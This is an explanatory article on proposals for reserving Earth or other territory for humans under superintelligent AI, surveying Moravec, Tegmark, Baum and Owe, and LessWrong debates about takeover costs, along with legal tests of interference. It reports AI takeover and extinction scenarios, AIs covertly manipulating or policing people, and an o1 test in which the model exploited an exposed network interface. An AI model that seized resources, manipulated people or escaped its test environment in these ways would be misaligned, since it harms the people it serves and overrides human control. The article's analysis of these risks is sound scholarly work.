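# Protected human domains and non-interference guarantees from superintelligent AI

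## What a protected human domain is and who has proposed one

A protected human domain is a territory that humans keep and govern themselves, and that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) commits not to enter or manipulate. The idea is part of speculation about superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every cognitive task. Several writers expect such machines to outgrow human control, and some of them suggest that people could still live undisturbed if the machines left them a region, the Earth, the solar system or, in one version, the whole Milky Way. Neither such a domain nor a superintelligence exists.

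The proposal has two parts, the territory and a non-interference guarantee. The guarantee is the AI's commitment to stay out of the domain's affairs, together with whatever would make it keep that commitment. Without a guarantee, the domain is protected only until the AI wants the land. Interference means any outside act that the guarantee forbids. Writers disagree about which acts those are, and selling the inhabitants medicine or watching them from orbit may or may not count. Sovereignty means supreme authority over a territory, recognised by those outside it. A domain's inhabitants need not have it, just as animals in a wildlife reserve are protected from hunters but do not govern the reserve.

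The literature on protected human domains is thin, consisting mostly of a roboticist's essays from the 1990s, a few scenarios in a popular book, a philosophy preprint, a magazine article and some posts on an internet forum. Baum and Owe (2022) noted in *Earth-Cosmos Binary* that nobody had previously analysed in depth the division they defend. These writers rely on arguments, imagined scenarios and analogies, and none of them tests a guarantee on a machine.

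The proposals differ in what territory the domain covers, who may live there, who guards it, and why the AI would stay out. Writers mostly explain why it would stay out in one of three ways. Some rely on agreement, where both sides accept terms and have reasons to honour them. Others rely on design, where the AI's builders give it goals or rules that keep it away. A few expect the AI to be indifferent to the place and go elsewhere because it has no use for it.

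### Domains that rest on the AI's design

The fullest early version comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected robots to match the general competence of humans by about 2040 and then take over all paid work. Humans would keep the vote for themselves, tax the robot companies and pay out the money as a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. The companies would meanwhile move much of their research into space, because large and dangerous facilities would be heavily taxed on Earth, while asteroids and sunlight in space would cost little. Moravec called superintelligence that could grow without limit "too dangerous for Earth" and assigned it the rest of the galaxy.

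Moravec's rule for who may live on Earth is unusually exact. People could improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within "broad human bounds". Anyone who wanted to go further, for instance by replacing body and brain with machinery, would have to give up legal standing as a human, and with it the pension, the vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would receive a severance payment large enough for a homestead in space. Moravec (1994) kept the same rule in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*. The rule lets every inhabitant leave, but leaving would not be safe. Moravec thought that space would develop much faster than Earth, and that humans who left late might routinely be "eaten", their matter and useful thoughts absorbed by something stronger.

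In this scheme, builders restrain the machines by writing laws into them. Moravec wanted the whole body of corporate law, including human rights and anti-trust provisions, built into each robot company as part of its character, like the rules that bind robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction. "Police" clauses would oblige law-abiding companies to act together against a rogue one, and might later extend to defending the planet. The Moon might also be off limits, at least to businesses that would change how it looks.

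Moravec's Earth, though, only partly meets the definition above. The dangerous growth stays outside it, but robots live among the people and serve them, and the companies compete for customers by building ever more accurate models of human psychology. He expected them to steer people with small cues, as adults redirect toddlers, and he did not treat this manipulation as a breach. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a notice of his book *Robot*, records his comparison of future humans with animals in a nature preserve, or with pets. That comparison later became a standing objection to protected domains.

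Two of the scenarios in *Life 3.0* (2017), a book by the physicist Max Tegmark, also depend on how the AI is designed. Tegmark describes twelve ways the arrival of advanced AI might turn out, as possibilities rather than recommendations. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarised all twelve for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. In the gatekeeper scenario, people build a superintelligence whose only task is to prevent another superintelligence, and which interferes as little as that task allows. Humans live with cyborgs and with helper robots slightly less intelligent than themselves, and technology never advances past that point. This comes close to a non-interference guarantee, but its one exception is large because it permanently closes a whole branch of research to everyone.

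The protector god scenario is different, although it would look similar to the people living in it. A nearly omnipotent AI maximises human happiness, but intervenes only in ways that leave people feeling in charge of their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. The inhabitants would wrongly report that nobody interferes with them. So a guarantee cannot be checked just by asking the people it protects, and anyone who proposes a domain has to say whether people must actually be free from interference or only feel that they are.

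*Sanctuary for Humans*, a short post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk and reasoning, gives a less familiar reason for creating a protected domain. It assumes that researchers succeed in making AI safe, so that humans will decide what becomes of the universe. They could fill it with biological humans much like those alive now, or with something stranger, such as digital minds, and the stranger future might be better. The post argues that people alive today are poor judges of this because their own survival depends on the answer: "It's hard to reason with a gun pointed at your head." It proposes settling the question of survival first, by reserving the Earth or the solar system for humans only, forever, so that people can then think about everything else more calmly.

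People who doubt that the sanctuary will last will still fear death, so the benefit depends on a guarantee they find credible, and the post doesn't describe one. The post also leaves open who is covered. The commitment is to everyone currently alive, while the territory is for humans without a time limit, so it is unclear what is promised to children born there. Fear of death is also not the only thing that might influence people's judgement, since someone entirely safe may still want the galaxies to contain creatures like their grandchildren. One reader replied that the word "sanctuary" conflates humanity getting to live with humanity keeping control of the future. The reader suggested that an AI with only a little kindness towards humans might let them live but keep control of the future for itself.

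### Bargains over the rest of the universe

Hugo de Garis, a former professor of computer science, described a conflict that a protected human domain might settle, though he did not propose one. He calls godlike machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and expects humanity to split over whether to build them. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's summary of an interview with him, Cosmists want to build artilects so that intelligence can expand into the universe, while Terrans oppose it because superintelligence may eliminate or marginalise humanity. De Garis foresees a war between the two camps, with billions dead according to his estimate in a 2025 article in the online magazine Mindplex.

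The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in the Mindplex article, thinks merging with the machines would not resolve the quarrel. He expects that the machine part of a hybrid would be so much larger than the human part that the result would resemble a human brain joined to a cockroach's, and that Terrans would hate the hybrid as much as the machine. If he is right, the compromise still available is to live apart.

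Baum and Owe consider whether humans should be replaced by something superior in every morally relevant respect if all humans would die in the process, a question they call difficult. Some people intuitively favour making things better wherever possible, while others recoil at killing everyone. Baum and Owe propose a compromise that gives each intuition its own part of space. Earth and some of the space around it would stay as they are, for humans and other Earth-life, and advanced technology would rearrange the rest of the reachable universe to achieve as much moral value as it can. The proposal leaves open where the boundary runs, which values govern the rest of the universe, and what people do in their own part. Even a reserve the size of the Milky Way would leave almost all of the reachable universe to be rearranged. Baum and Owe report that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar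 case in 2014, with the Milky Way kept for Earth-life and almost everything else turned into matter arranged to produce pleasure.

They also consider objections. A strict optimiser would argue that Earth could be improved too, and they accept the logic and admit that they cannot definitively refute it. They more firmly reject the strict preservationist's view that the whole cosmos should be left alone, because it seems clear to them that a living planet is worth more than a dead one. They also doubt that Earth could be preserved in any real sense if humans and superior beings lived side by side, as others would prefer. They conclude that the case for the division is strong but not conclusive.

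One of their arguments is that the division hedges against error. If an AI misread its instructions and filled the rest of the universe with something worthless, such as smiley faces, Earth would remain. But they concede in a footnote that the failure might also break the boundary, and Earth would then be lost too. An AI that badly misunderstands what humans value may also misunderstand the boundary. The division therefore protects much less against mistakes about what the AI will obey than against mistakes about what to do with the rest of the universe.

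Another difficulty with calling this an agreement is that all its parties are human, whether Terrans and Cosmists or rival groups of developers. The AI only carries out the terms they settled. Its compliance depends on how it was designed, so the agreement can fail in any way the design can.

Tegmark's libertarian utopia is closer to a contract with the AI itself. Humans, cyborgs, uploads (human minds copied into computers) and superintelligences share the planet peacefully because they all respect property rights. Tegmark divides the Earth into machine zones, mixed zones and human-only zones, and bars machines of human-level intelligence or above from the human-only zones. Of these schemes, only this one makes the domain a patchwork of land on a planet that superintelligences also occupy.

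Notes from a workshop on Moravec (1992), *Pigs in Cyberspace*, an essay about minds living as software, describe a harsher deal. In it, Moravec imagined the machines taking all the raw material of the Earth, including human bodies, and giving people an improved synthetic environment to live in instead. He then argued against this scenario because people would have to strip out the layers of sensation that make them individuals to compete with the other software, and what survived would not be human. He suggested instead scattered "pockets of humanity" in a universe that the machines run.

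### Machines that leave unasked

*Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, another LessWrong post, argues that an economy run by artificial superintelligence (ASI) would drift away from the human one without anyone designing the separation and, at first, without any agreement. The superintelligent economy would run too fast for people to take part in and grow too complex for them to follow. Its demand would shift to resources that humans do not value, and it would move to orbital platforms, the deep ocean or asteroids, where conditions for computing are better. Humans would go on trading with one another in crafts, care, food and art, and after some generations it might seem to them that superintelligence had never happened. On this view, the danger lies in trying to force the superintelligence to stay and serve humans.

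The argument is weakest in its claim about what the machine would want. The author gives the resources it would seek joke names, such as "hyperwaffles", to make the point that humans could no more understand them than medieval peasants could understand blockchain mining. That may be true, but then no one can examine the claim on which the argument depends. If the machine's wants are unknown, there is as much reason to expect it to compete with humans for iron and sunlight as to expect it not to.

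One reader asked why humans would survive the period in which a maturing AI works out what it needs. It might block the sun for a year or ten to gain computing power, and only afterwards learn to do without other planets' biospheres. The author agreed that the transition would be extremely dangerous and that the argument favours not building superintelligence at all, but wanted to plan for separation anyway because somebody will almost certainly build one by accident. Another reader asked what would happen if humans tried to make a second superintelligence. The author replied that the first would come to see human space as a threat, so the two sides would need to communicate and bind themselves in advance. The first AI would also passively monitor human activity. The theory therefore no longer rests on indifference alone, since the AI would care about at least one thing that people might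 do, and the two sides would need to agree on terms.

In the Mindplex article, a self-described Cosmist expects a gentler departure, in which most artilects eventually move to the stars and leave the solar system to "organic humans 1.0", keeping "some kind of embassy" for anyone who later wants to join them as an upload. The article supports this with an analogy to gut bacteria, which thrive inside larger creatures that need them. The analogy fits poorly because people cannot digest properly without their gut bacteria, and the article names nothing that a superintelligence would need from humans.

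### Who guards the border

The table compares the proposals on the four questions. It includes Tegmark's zookeeper scenario, in which an omnipotent AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. The scenario is included because it meets the first two conditions, a place and human inhabitants, though it fails the rest. None of the three answers describes its basis, because the AI simply wants to keep some people.

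| Proposal | What it reserves | Who lives there | Who guards it | Why the AI stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's Earth | Earth, perhaps the Moon | Biological humans, with robot servants | Robot companies bound by built-in law | Design |
| Baum and Owe's division | Earth and its vicinity | Humans and other Earth-life | Not specified | A pact among humans, carried out by design |
| *Sanctuary for Humans* | Earth or the solar system | Humans only | Not specified | Design, if AI safety succeeds |
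| Tegmark's libertarian utopia | Human-only zones on Earth | Humans | Property law | Agreement |
| Tegmark's gatekeeper | No particular territory | Humans, cyborgs, weaker robots | The gatekeeper AI | Design, with one exception |
| Tegmark's protector god | No particular territory | Humans | The AI, in secret | It does not stay out |
| Tegmark's zookeeper | Wherever the AI keeps them | Some humans | The AI | It does not stay out |
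| *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* | The human economy | Humans | Each side watches its own border | Indifference, then agreement |
| Mindplex's exodus | The solar system | Organic humans | Not specified | Departure and goodwill |

The column for guards has the fewest entries. Most of them name the AI itself or something that AIs operate, although the arrangement is meant to protect people from AI. Moravec gave the question of guards the most thought. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* profile, Charles Platt suggested to him that the police clauses were a second set of rules to repair breaches of the first, and that the system still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec answered, and added that everything would depend on how people made the machines and their laws.

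He expected the laws to lose force beyond Earth. A robot company might go bankrupt and leave its research division in space with no owner, and the division would rewrite itself without direction from human voters. He called the result "superintelligent wildlife". It would use up the material around it and eventually turn to the Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he told Platt, and he expected the takeover to be quick and painless.

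## What sparing Earth would cost a superintelligence

A common reply to fears like Moravec's is that machines loose in space would not need the Earth, because it is a tiny part of the solar system. The share of the Sun's light that the Earth receives is one measure of how small a part it is.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light reaches the Earth's orbit, it has spread over an imaginary sphere with an area of 4πd², where d is the distance from the Sun to the Earth. The Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of that light with an area of πR². The share it intercepts is one area divided by the other:

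πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

Earth has a radius of 6.37 million metres and orbits 149.6 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output.

The figure matters if a superintelligence builds a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that surrounds a star and captures its whole output. The collectors would absorb visible light and emit infrared, which plants cannot use, so the AI would have to leave a gap for the Earth (the waste heat is a separate problem). The share above is the minimum loss from the gap, since it assumes that collectors farther out catch all the light that passes through the gap and misses the planet.

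### The billionaire's $77

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, accepts that Earth receives only a tiny share of the Sun's light but rejects the conclusion that a superintelligence would therefore spare it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, a September 2024 essay, he applied the same share to the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. It comes to $77.18, and Arnault does not send $77.18 to strangers who ask for it. He could spend that much on an expensive cookie, but he would do so because he wanted the cookie, and his fortune would explain very little of the purchase. Yudkowsky was answering only people who grant that an AI may not care about humans and who rely on the size of the solar system alone to argue that it would spare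 Earth.

Readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, a share of his wealth more than a million times larger than the share of sunlight that Earth needs. Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this objection. He argued that Arnault could spend $77 on only about two billion things before running out of money, and that there are far more things than that to spend it on.

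That answer works if humanity is a random item on a very long list. Several readers thought it was not, because humans already exist, built the AI, and are asking to keep something rather than receive it. Another reader replied with a speech in which an imagined GPT-100 tells humans, who set aside only scraps of low-value land for other species, that every earlier model would want an Earth too. The objecting readers' reasons for singling humans out would matter only to a mind that already cares about gratitude or about who was there first.

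Trade with humans might benefit a superintelligence enough to make up for the resources it gives up by sparing Earth. This hope usually rests on Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which holds that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours to have thirty of each, and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia makes thirty extra buns and swaps them for fifteen of Sylvania's hot dogs, they work 25 and 45 hours for the same result.

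The law of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading. It assumes that both sides keep their land and go on existing, so it does not show that trading is better than taking the other side's land. Horses could still pull loads after cars arrived, but their work no longer always paid for their hay. Europeans could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but the Europeans valued the land more than the trade. For trade to save the Earth, people would have to use its sunlight to make something the AI values more than what the AI could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks that would be rather odd.

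One reader called this incomplete, since countries of very unequal strength often trade without conquering each other. Victims of conquest fight back, other powers learn to distrust the conqueror, and the atoms in a human body are easy to get elsewhere. Another reader answered that these deterrents disappear once an AI has technology that makes it self-sufficient and lets it kill everyone before anyone can respond. They then disagreed about whether such technology would arrive in one jump or spread slowly enough for people to build defences, and neither had a way to settle it. Both positions make Earth's safety depend on the threats and incentives an AI would face if it tried to take the planet, rather than on how much it would give up by sparing it.

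The argument also assumes that the AI would want all the sunlight rather than a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky expects companies to keep replacing easygoing AIs with more driven ones because driven ones solve harder problems and earn more. He adds that a lazy agent might still build a tireless one to serve it. As evidence, he cites a test in which o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, was asked to break into a program that had failed to start because of a bug. The model scanned the network, found an exposed control interface, and started a fresh copy of the program with a command that printed the answer. This is decent evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but weak evidence that it produces a desire for ever more resources, because the model was pursuing a goal the testers had set and stopped when it had the answer.

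### Whether an AI might care slightly

All of this assumes an AI with no interest in humans. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, debated that assumption with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano guessed that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. He argued that with so little to gain, even a very faint preference for or against human survival would determine whether the AI spared humans. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting wildlife and on honouring gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

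Christiano defined "kindness" as caring about what existing weak agents want, measured by the share of resources an agent would devote to it. Soares renamed it "pseudokindness" because the everyday word has too many other connotations. Christiano estimated that humans would devote more than a millionth of their resources to it. He understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI would devote less than a trillionth, and he asked why they expected a million times less kindness than in the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

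He expected a little kindness to survive in a machine for several reasons. Minds that come out of messy processes have many separate preferences, which gives kindness many chances to appear. Training also pushes AI systems to imitate humans and to seem kind to them. And hardly anything selects against a preference that uses a trillionth of an agent's resources. The one counter-argument he found compelling was that evolution shaped humans while they were still stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes clever, so training has time to remove whatever kindness it began with. He thought this would happen only if kindness were a handicap in training.

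Soares granted that a trillionth of an AI's resources, used in precisely the right way, would give people alive today a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubted that an AI would use them that way. It might grant everyone wishes, and only the most careful people would come through unharmed. If it satisfied a baby's wishes, it is unclear whether the baby should ever grow up. He also doubted that humans are pseudokind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them become wiser creatures who understand friendship. A being that cares about weaker beings may want to improve them in ways they would not have asked for.

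Christiano thought this was a misleading picture of ordinary help. He argued that when people try to help a creature and it plainly hates the help, most of them try something else, and that in practice respecting someone's wishes often means respecting their independence. Soares replied that the creatures might approve each step and still end up in a state they would have rejected at the start. By the end he had shifted slightly, giving at least a one in a thousand chance that an AI would keep existing humans around and warp them to its taste instead of killing them. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions at about 50%.

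Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, described the kind of slight caring that a protected domain needs. He suggested that the simplest version of pseudokindness is strict non-intervention, in which the AI lets people and their surroundings carry on as a closed system with a fixed allotment of resources. Unlike granting wishes, this would not require the AI to have a theory of what humans really want. Soares's fish example shows the difficulty with this approach, which is that an AI that cares enough to give up resources for the domain, and has opinions about how its inhabitants should develop, will be tempted to meddle. The AI therefore has to care about humans and also care that they run their own affairs.

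Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that a concept like "existing weak agents" would survive a superintelligence thinking hard about it. People once cared about the spirits they believed made their crops grow, and their descendants stopped without feeling cruel, because the category no longer made sense to them. Another participant raised a worse possibility. An AI that picks up a trillionth of human kindness may also pick up a trillionth of the human taste for power over others. Christiano accepted that an AI might have preferences that conflict with human ones, but he objected to the confident claim that it would have no preferences about humans at all.

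The exchange rests on one example, the human species, and on guesses about how training shapes machines, so it doesn't justify near certainty in either answer. That uncertainty is closer to Christiano's position than to Yudkowsky's. But Christiano mostly defends survival, and people can survive without a protected domain.

### What the sunlight figure leaves out

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) compares the resources an AI would need to keep people alive with those it would need to preserve the Earth. Ryan Greenblatt wrote it for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, and described it as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. He estimated that keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth of an AI's resources or less. Keeping them in their bodies would take more, and preserving the Earth more still, though probably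 under a billionth. An AI only slightly motivated to keep people alive might therefore boil the oceans and put the survivors in a shelter. Yudkowsky made a related point about energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. The Earth intercepts about 200,000 times that much, so even allowing for the energy lost in growing food, an AI that only wanted people alive would not need to leave them a sunlit planet.

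Sunlight is the smallest part of what a superintelligence would give up by sparing the Earth. The planet has about three millionths of the solar system's mass, which is several thousand times its share of the sunlight. Excluding the Sun, it has about a five-hundredth of the remaining mass, and about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets. A superintelligence would also start on Earth, among the existing mines, factories and data centres. If it left the Earth alone from the beginning, it would have to move its industry elsewhere before it had grown much, when its resources were smallest and the move would take up the largest share of them.

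Greenblatt and Christiano both think that an AI would mainly lose time by sparing Earth. Industrialising the planet as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, so sparing it would mean going more slowly or taking a detour. Greenblatt guessed that this would delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. For an AI that plans to spread through the universe over ten billion years, a month is about one part in 120 billion of that time, so he puts the loss at well under a billionth.

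Delay is a much bigger loss for an AI that values the near future above the far future. If it discounts the future at 5% a year, as a commercial investor might, a month's delay loses it about 0.4% of everything it hopes to gain, which is millions of times more than a billionth. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI has less to gain from a slow and risky takeover, so it is also more likely to accept a deal.

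Competition can have the same effect as impatience. A few days make almost no difference to what all the AIs together will eventually own, but if several are racing each other, one that gains a few days may end up with a much larger share. Christiano considered conflict among AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. In such a race, an AI that spared the Earth on its own would fall behind the others, and the loss would be small again only if they all agreed to spare it.

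The people living in the domain may also pose a risk to the AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares pointed out that humans who had built one superintelligence could build a rival, and that killing them sounds much easier than watching them all. Carl Shulman, a researcher who sided with Christiano, replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human, using not many more resources than it would take to feed them. He is probably right about the resources, but policing people that closely would take away much of the freedom from interference that a domain is supposed to protect.

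Greenblatt guessed that an AI that had taken over would be about 85% likely to have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and that there was about a 20% chance a small motivation would not be enough. Counting all causes of death, including the takeover itself, he expected about half of all people to die and put the chance of extinction at roughly 25%.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin estimated that an AI takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. He thought either few people or nearly everyone would die, because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and an AI that had to fight them would probably kill almost all of them. He also doubted that a rogue AI would consider how many galaxies it would lose by sparing Earth. He argued that when today's models defy people, they have usually slipped into a hallucinatory or deliberately malicious persona.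 If superintelligent systems fail in the same way, calculating what Earth is worth to them won't predict what they do. Present systems may be a poor guide here, but they are the only ones available.

### The Sun as raw material

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that a superintelligence would want the Sun's matter as well as its light. She drew on a result by the physicist Seth Lloyd, who showed that the maximum number of calculations a computer can perform per second is proportional to its energy, most of which is in its mass. Nearly all the mass within four light years of Earth is in the Sun. Taylor predicted that AI would turn at least half of the Sun's mass into machines within 10,000 years. She expected competing AIs to do this to get ahead of each other, and a single unified AI to do it to develop technology sooner.

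Readers questioned whether the Sun could be dismantled that quickly. One estimated that pulling it apart against its own gravity takes about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 20 million years. Doing it in 10,000 years would therefore take up to 2,000 times the Sun's power. Others thought that a very large number of fusion reactors, fuelled with gas from the Sun, could supply that power. Taylor conceded that she was mostly speculating about the technology.

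If she is right about the motive, the sunlight figure understates what an AI would give up by sparing Earth. The domain would need a star, or an artificial replacement for one, and the Sun contains almost all the mass in the solar system. The domain would also lose the Earth before the Sun if, as Taylor expects, an AI could use up the Earth to get enough computing power to work out how to dismantle the Sun.

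A reader who objected strongly to the whole idea suggested that the AI could collect a little of the Sun's light, too little for anyone on Earth to notice, and send probes to dismantle the neighbouring stars instead. The reader guessed that this would delay the AI by a few years at most. The Sun is very valuable to an AI that cannot leave the solar system or is in a hurry, but otherwise it is a negligible share of the galaxy's hundred billion or so stars.

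### When the size of space helps

Sparing the Earth might take only a negligible share of an AI's resources, but whether that is small enough for the AI to do it depends on how it cares about weaker beings. Let C be the resources that sparing the Earth uses up, and T the total that the AI can reach. One kind of agent sets aside a fixed share s of whatever it owns for the wishes of weaker beings. That share covers the Earth if sT is greater than C, so a larger universe makes the Earth safer. Christiano and Greenblatt have this kind of agent in mind, and for it a share of a trillionth can be enough.

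Another kind of agent adds up value, counting each unit of resources as 1 and an intact Earth as w, and spares the Earth only if w is greater than C. The total T does not appear in that condition. Such an AI could prefer a universe with humans in it, other things being equal, and still take the Earth because it prefers what it could make out of C. If sparing the Earth mainly causes delay, it sets back the AI's whole expansion, so C grows with T and w is less likely to exceed C in a larger universe.

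One of Greenblatt's readers illustrated this point with fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the grocery budget on apples. Similarly, a billionth of the reachable universe may be an entire galaxy, and an AI that liked the Earth slightly might like a galaxy more. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI that would give up that billionth to spare the Earth, whatever else it could do with it. He thinks this is a natural way to care, and notes that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The reader thought it natural for humans but a bad fit for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. Nobody has evidence about whether a superintelligence would care in this way.

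The size of space therefore helps only if the AI's values already strongly incline it to spare Earth. In a huge universe Earth is a tiny share of the total, but that matters only to an agent that already gives shares away. Proposals that rely on indifference, in which the machines simply leave for somewhere better, need more than a big universe. They also need an AI that doesn't want Earth or the Sun, or that minds depriving people of them.

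## Tests of interference: entry, coercion, harm and observation

Even an AI that didn't want to deprive people of the Earth would need to know exactly what it had promised not to do, and proposals for protected domains mostly don't specify this. Interference could mean entering the domain (a no-entry test), forcing the inhabitants' choices (no coercion), leaving them worse off (no harm) or, on the strictest reading, changing anything inside the domain (no effect).

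International law bears on each of these tests because states have long argued about how far they must leave each other alone. It offers only an analogy, since its rules were written for states, which can usually retaliate or find allies. Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members, but a protected domain's equality with a superintelligence would be only formal.

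### Entry

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter requires members to refrain from the threat or use of force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 2(7) bars intervention more broadly, in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", but it restrains the United Nations itself, not the member states, and makes an exception for measures that enforce peace. An AI that promised only to follow these two provisions would be promising little more than not to attack or threaten the domain.

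The rule against merely crossing a border comes from custom, meaning what states regularly do because they believe the law requires it. The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). Nicaragua complained that the United States had armed and paid rebels known as the contras, mined its harbours and flown aircraft over its territory. The Court held that a government's aircraft infringe another state's sovereignty by flying over it without permission, and it did not ask whether the flights had done any damage.

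Entry is the easiest test to check, because a machine is either inside the domain or outside it. The test is harder to apply when the AI can act inside the domain without sending anything there. Lawyers have faced the same problem with hacking. Their fullest attempt at an answer is the Tallinn Manual 2.0, written by an international group of experts whom a NATO-linked cyber defence centre in Estonia brought together. Jensen (2018), who helped write the Manual, explains in his article *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* that every expert had to accept a rule before it was included, and that a commentary under each rule records where they disagreed. The Manual describes the law as the experts understood it in June 2016 and has no legal force.

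Rule 4 prohibits states from conducting cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. All the experts accepted the rule, but it does not specify which operations are violations. They agreed that an agent who enters a country and plugs in a memory stick carrying malicious software violates that country's sovereignty, because the agent is physically there. For remote operations, *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Schmitt and Vihul, 2017) gives the two grounds the group settled on. Schmitt directed the project and Vihul was its managing editor.

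One ground for finding a violation of sovereignty is damage to the state's territorial integrity. The Manual's experts agreed that physical damage counts, and so does a loss of function that requires physical repair, such as replacing hard drives. Their views varied on milder effects. Many operations break nothing, such as copying secrets or disrupting online trade, and the experts deliberately left many of these cases for states to settle. The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures destroyed about three-quarters of the computers and servers at the studio's main operations, so it would have violated American sovereignty if a state was responsible.

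The other ground requires no damage. A state also violates sovereignty if it interferes with, or takes over, functions that belong to government, such as holding elections, collecting taxes or delivering social services. Schmitt and Vihul think such interference may threaten a country more than the Sony attack did. This ground is also more useful for a protected domain, because a superintelligence could probably run the inhabitants' tax office better than they could, and under the Manual taking it over uninvited would be a violation however well the AI did the job.

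Some lawyers reject Rule 4. Gary Corn and Robert Taylor, a serving and a former lawyer at the US Department of Defense, argued that sovereignty is a principle from which other rules follow, and that infringing it is not in itself unlawful. Chatham House, a British policy institute, describes the view that an intrusion falling short of unlawful intervention may be unfriendly but breaks no law. According to *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, an article by Schmitt and Vihul, the Department had earlier taken a position closer to the Manual's. Jensen holds a third view, that states apply sovereignty differently on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and have so far left room for some operations on each other's networks. The German government essentially agrees with the Manual about physical damage. In 2024 the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that a third edition of the Manual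 was in preparation and that the threshold for violating sovereignty was still under discussion.

Schmitt and Vihul suggest that some of this reluctance arises because states seem to value their own freedom to operate abroad more than protection from others. The United States, which they call the most cyber-capable nation, has the most freedom to lose. A superintelligence negotiating a guarantee would have even more to lose, by a wide margin, and so would have strong reason to prefer the looser reading.

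These disputes would matter to anyone who tried to write the guarantee into an AI, because an AI told only to respect sovereignty would have to choose among interpretations on which lawyers still disagree. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider putting respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI to behave, so that American systems would refuse to help crush other countries. They want to reassure rival governments by ruling out threats to a country's survival. An AI could meet that standard while rewriting a country's laws, so it is far weaker than any of the four tests.

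### Coercion

In *Nicaragua*, the Court held that a state intervenes unlawfully when it uses coercion on matters that another state may decide freely, such as its political, economic, social and cultural system or its foreign policy. Paying, training and supplying the contras met this definition. The Court found it sufficient that the United States intended to coerce the Nicaraguan government, so it did not need to decide whether the United States also wanted to overthrow that government.

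The Court rejected Nicaragua's argument that US economic measures, taken together, amounted to systematic intervention. The United States had stopped its economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent and imposed a trade embargo. The Court also doubted that custom contains any general duty to avoid unfriendly acts, even between states that have signed a treaty of friendship.

An AI bound only by a rule against coercion could still do most of what it might want to do to the domain. It could undersell every business there, buy whatever the owners would sell, and offer the inhabitants better schools than their own, then withdraw everything once they relied on it. It would need threats or violence only if it had to act quickly. Coercion in the ordinary sense also requires a victim who knows about the pressure, so secretly altering a vote count would not qualify. The Manual's ground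 about government functions covers that case, but a no-coercion test by itself may not.

However, the Court said that it was defining only the aspects of the principle relevant to the dispute, and its finding concerned economic measures of the kind Nicaragua complained of. Nicaragua could look for other trading partners, but a domain surrounded by a single superintelligence would have nobody else to turn to. Cutting off its medicine or fuel might then force its choices as surely as an army would. A court that took this view would be extending the rule well beyond the 1986 judgment.

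### A cure that closes the hospitals

Suppose an AI outside the domain publishes a free recipe for a cheap pill that cures nearly every disease, and any competent chemist in the domain can make it. Within fifteen years the hospitals are mostly empty, the medical schools have closed for lack of students, and no one in the domain can identify a new infection without asking the AI.

The AI passes the no-entry test because it sent no machine into the domain and the inhabitants read the recipe for themselves. If it had sent the recipe to every telephone there, the result would depend on whether a signal that does no damage counts as entry, a question on which the Tallinn experts did not agree.

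Publishing the recipe for a cure also comfortably passes the no-coercion test. The Court held that strictly humanitarian aid is not unlawful intervention if it goes to everyone in need without discrimination. Aid for the contras and their dependants alone would not have qualified. A recipe that anyone can read does qualify, but one given only to one party's supporters would not. The Court was discussing aid to rebels, so it can hardly have required the government's approval, and a domain that had voted to keep its doctors could not object on this ground. Nor could it object if the AI declined to cure the next disease, since the Court did not regard ending aid as intervention.

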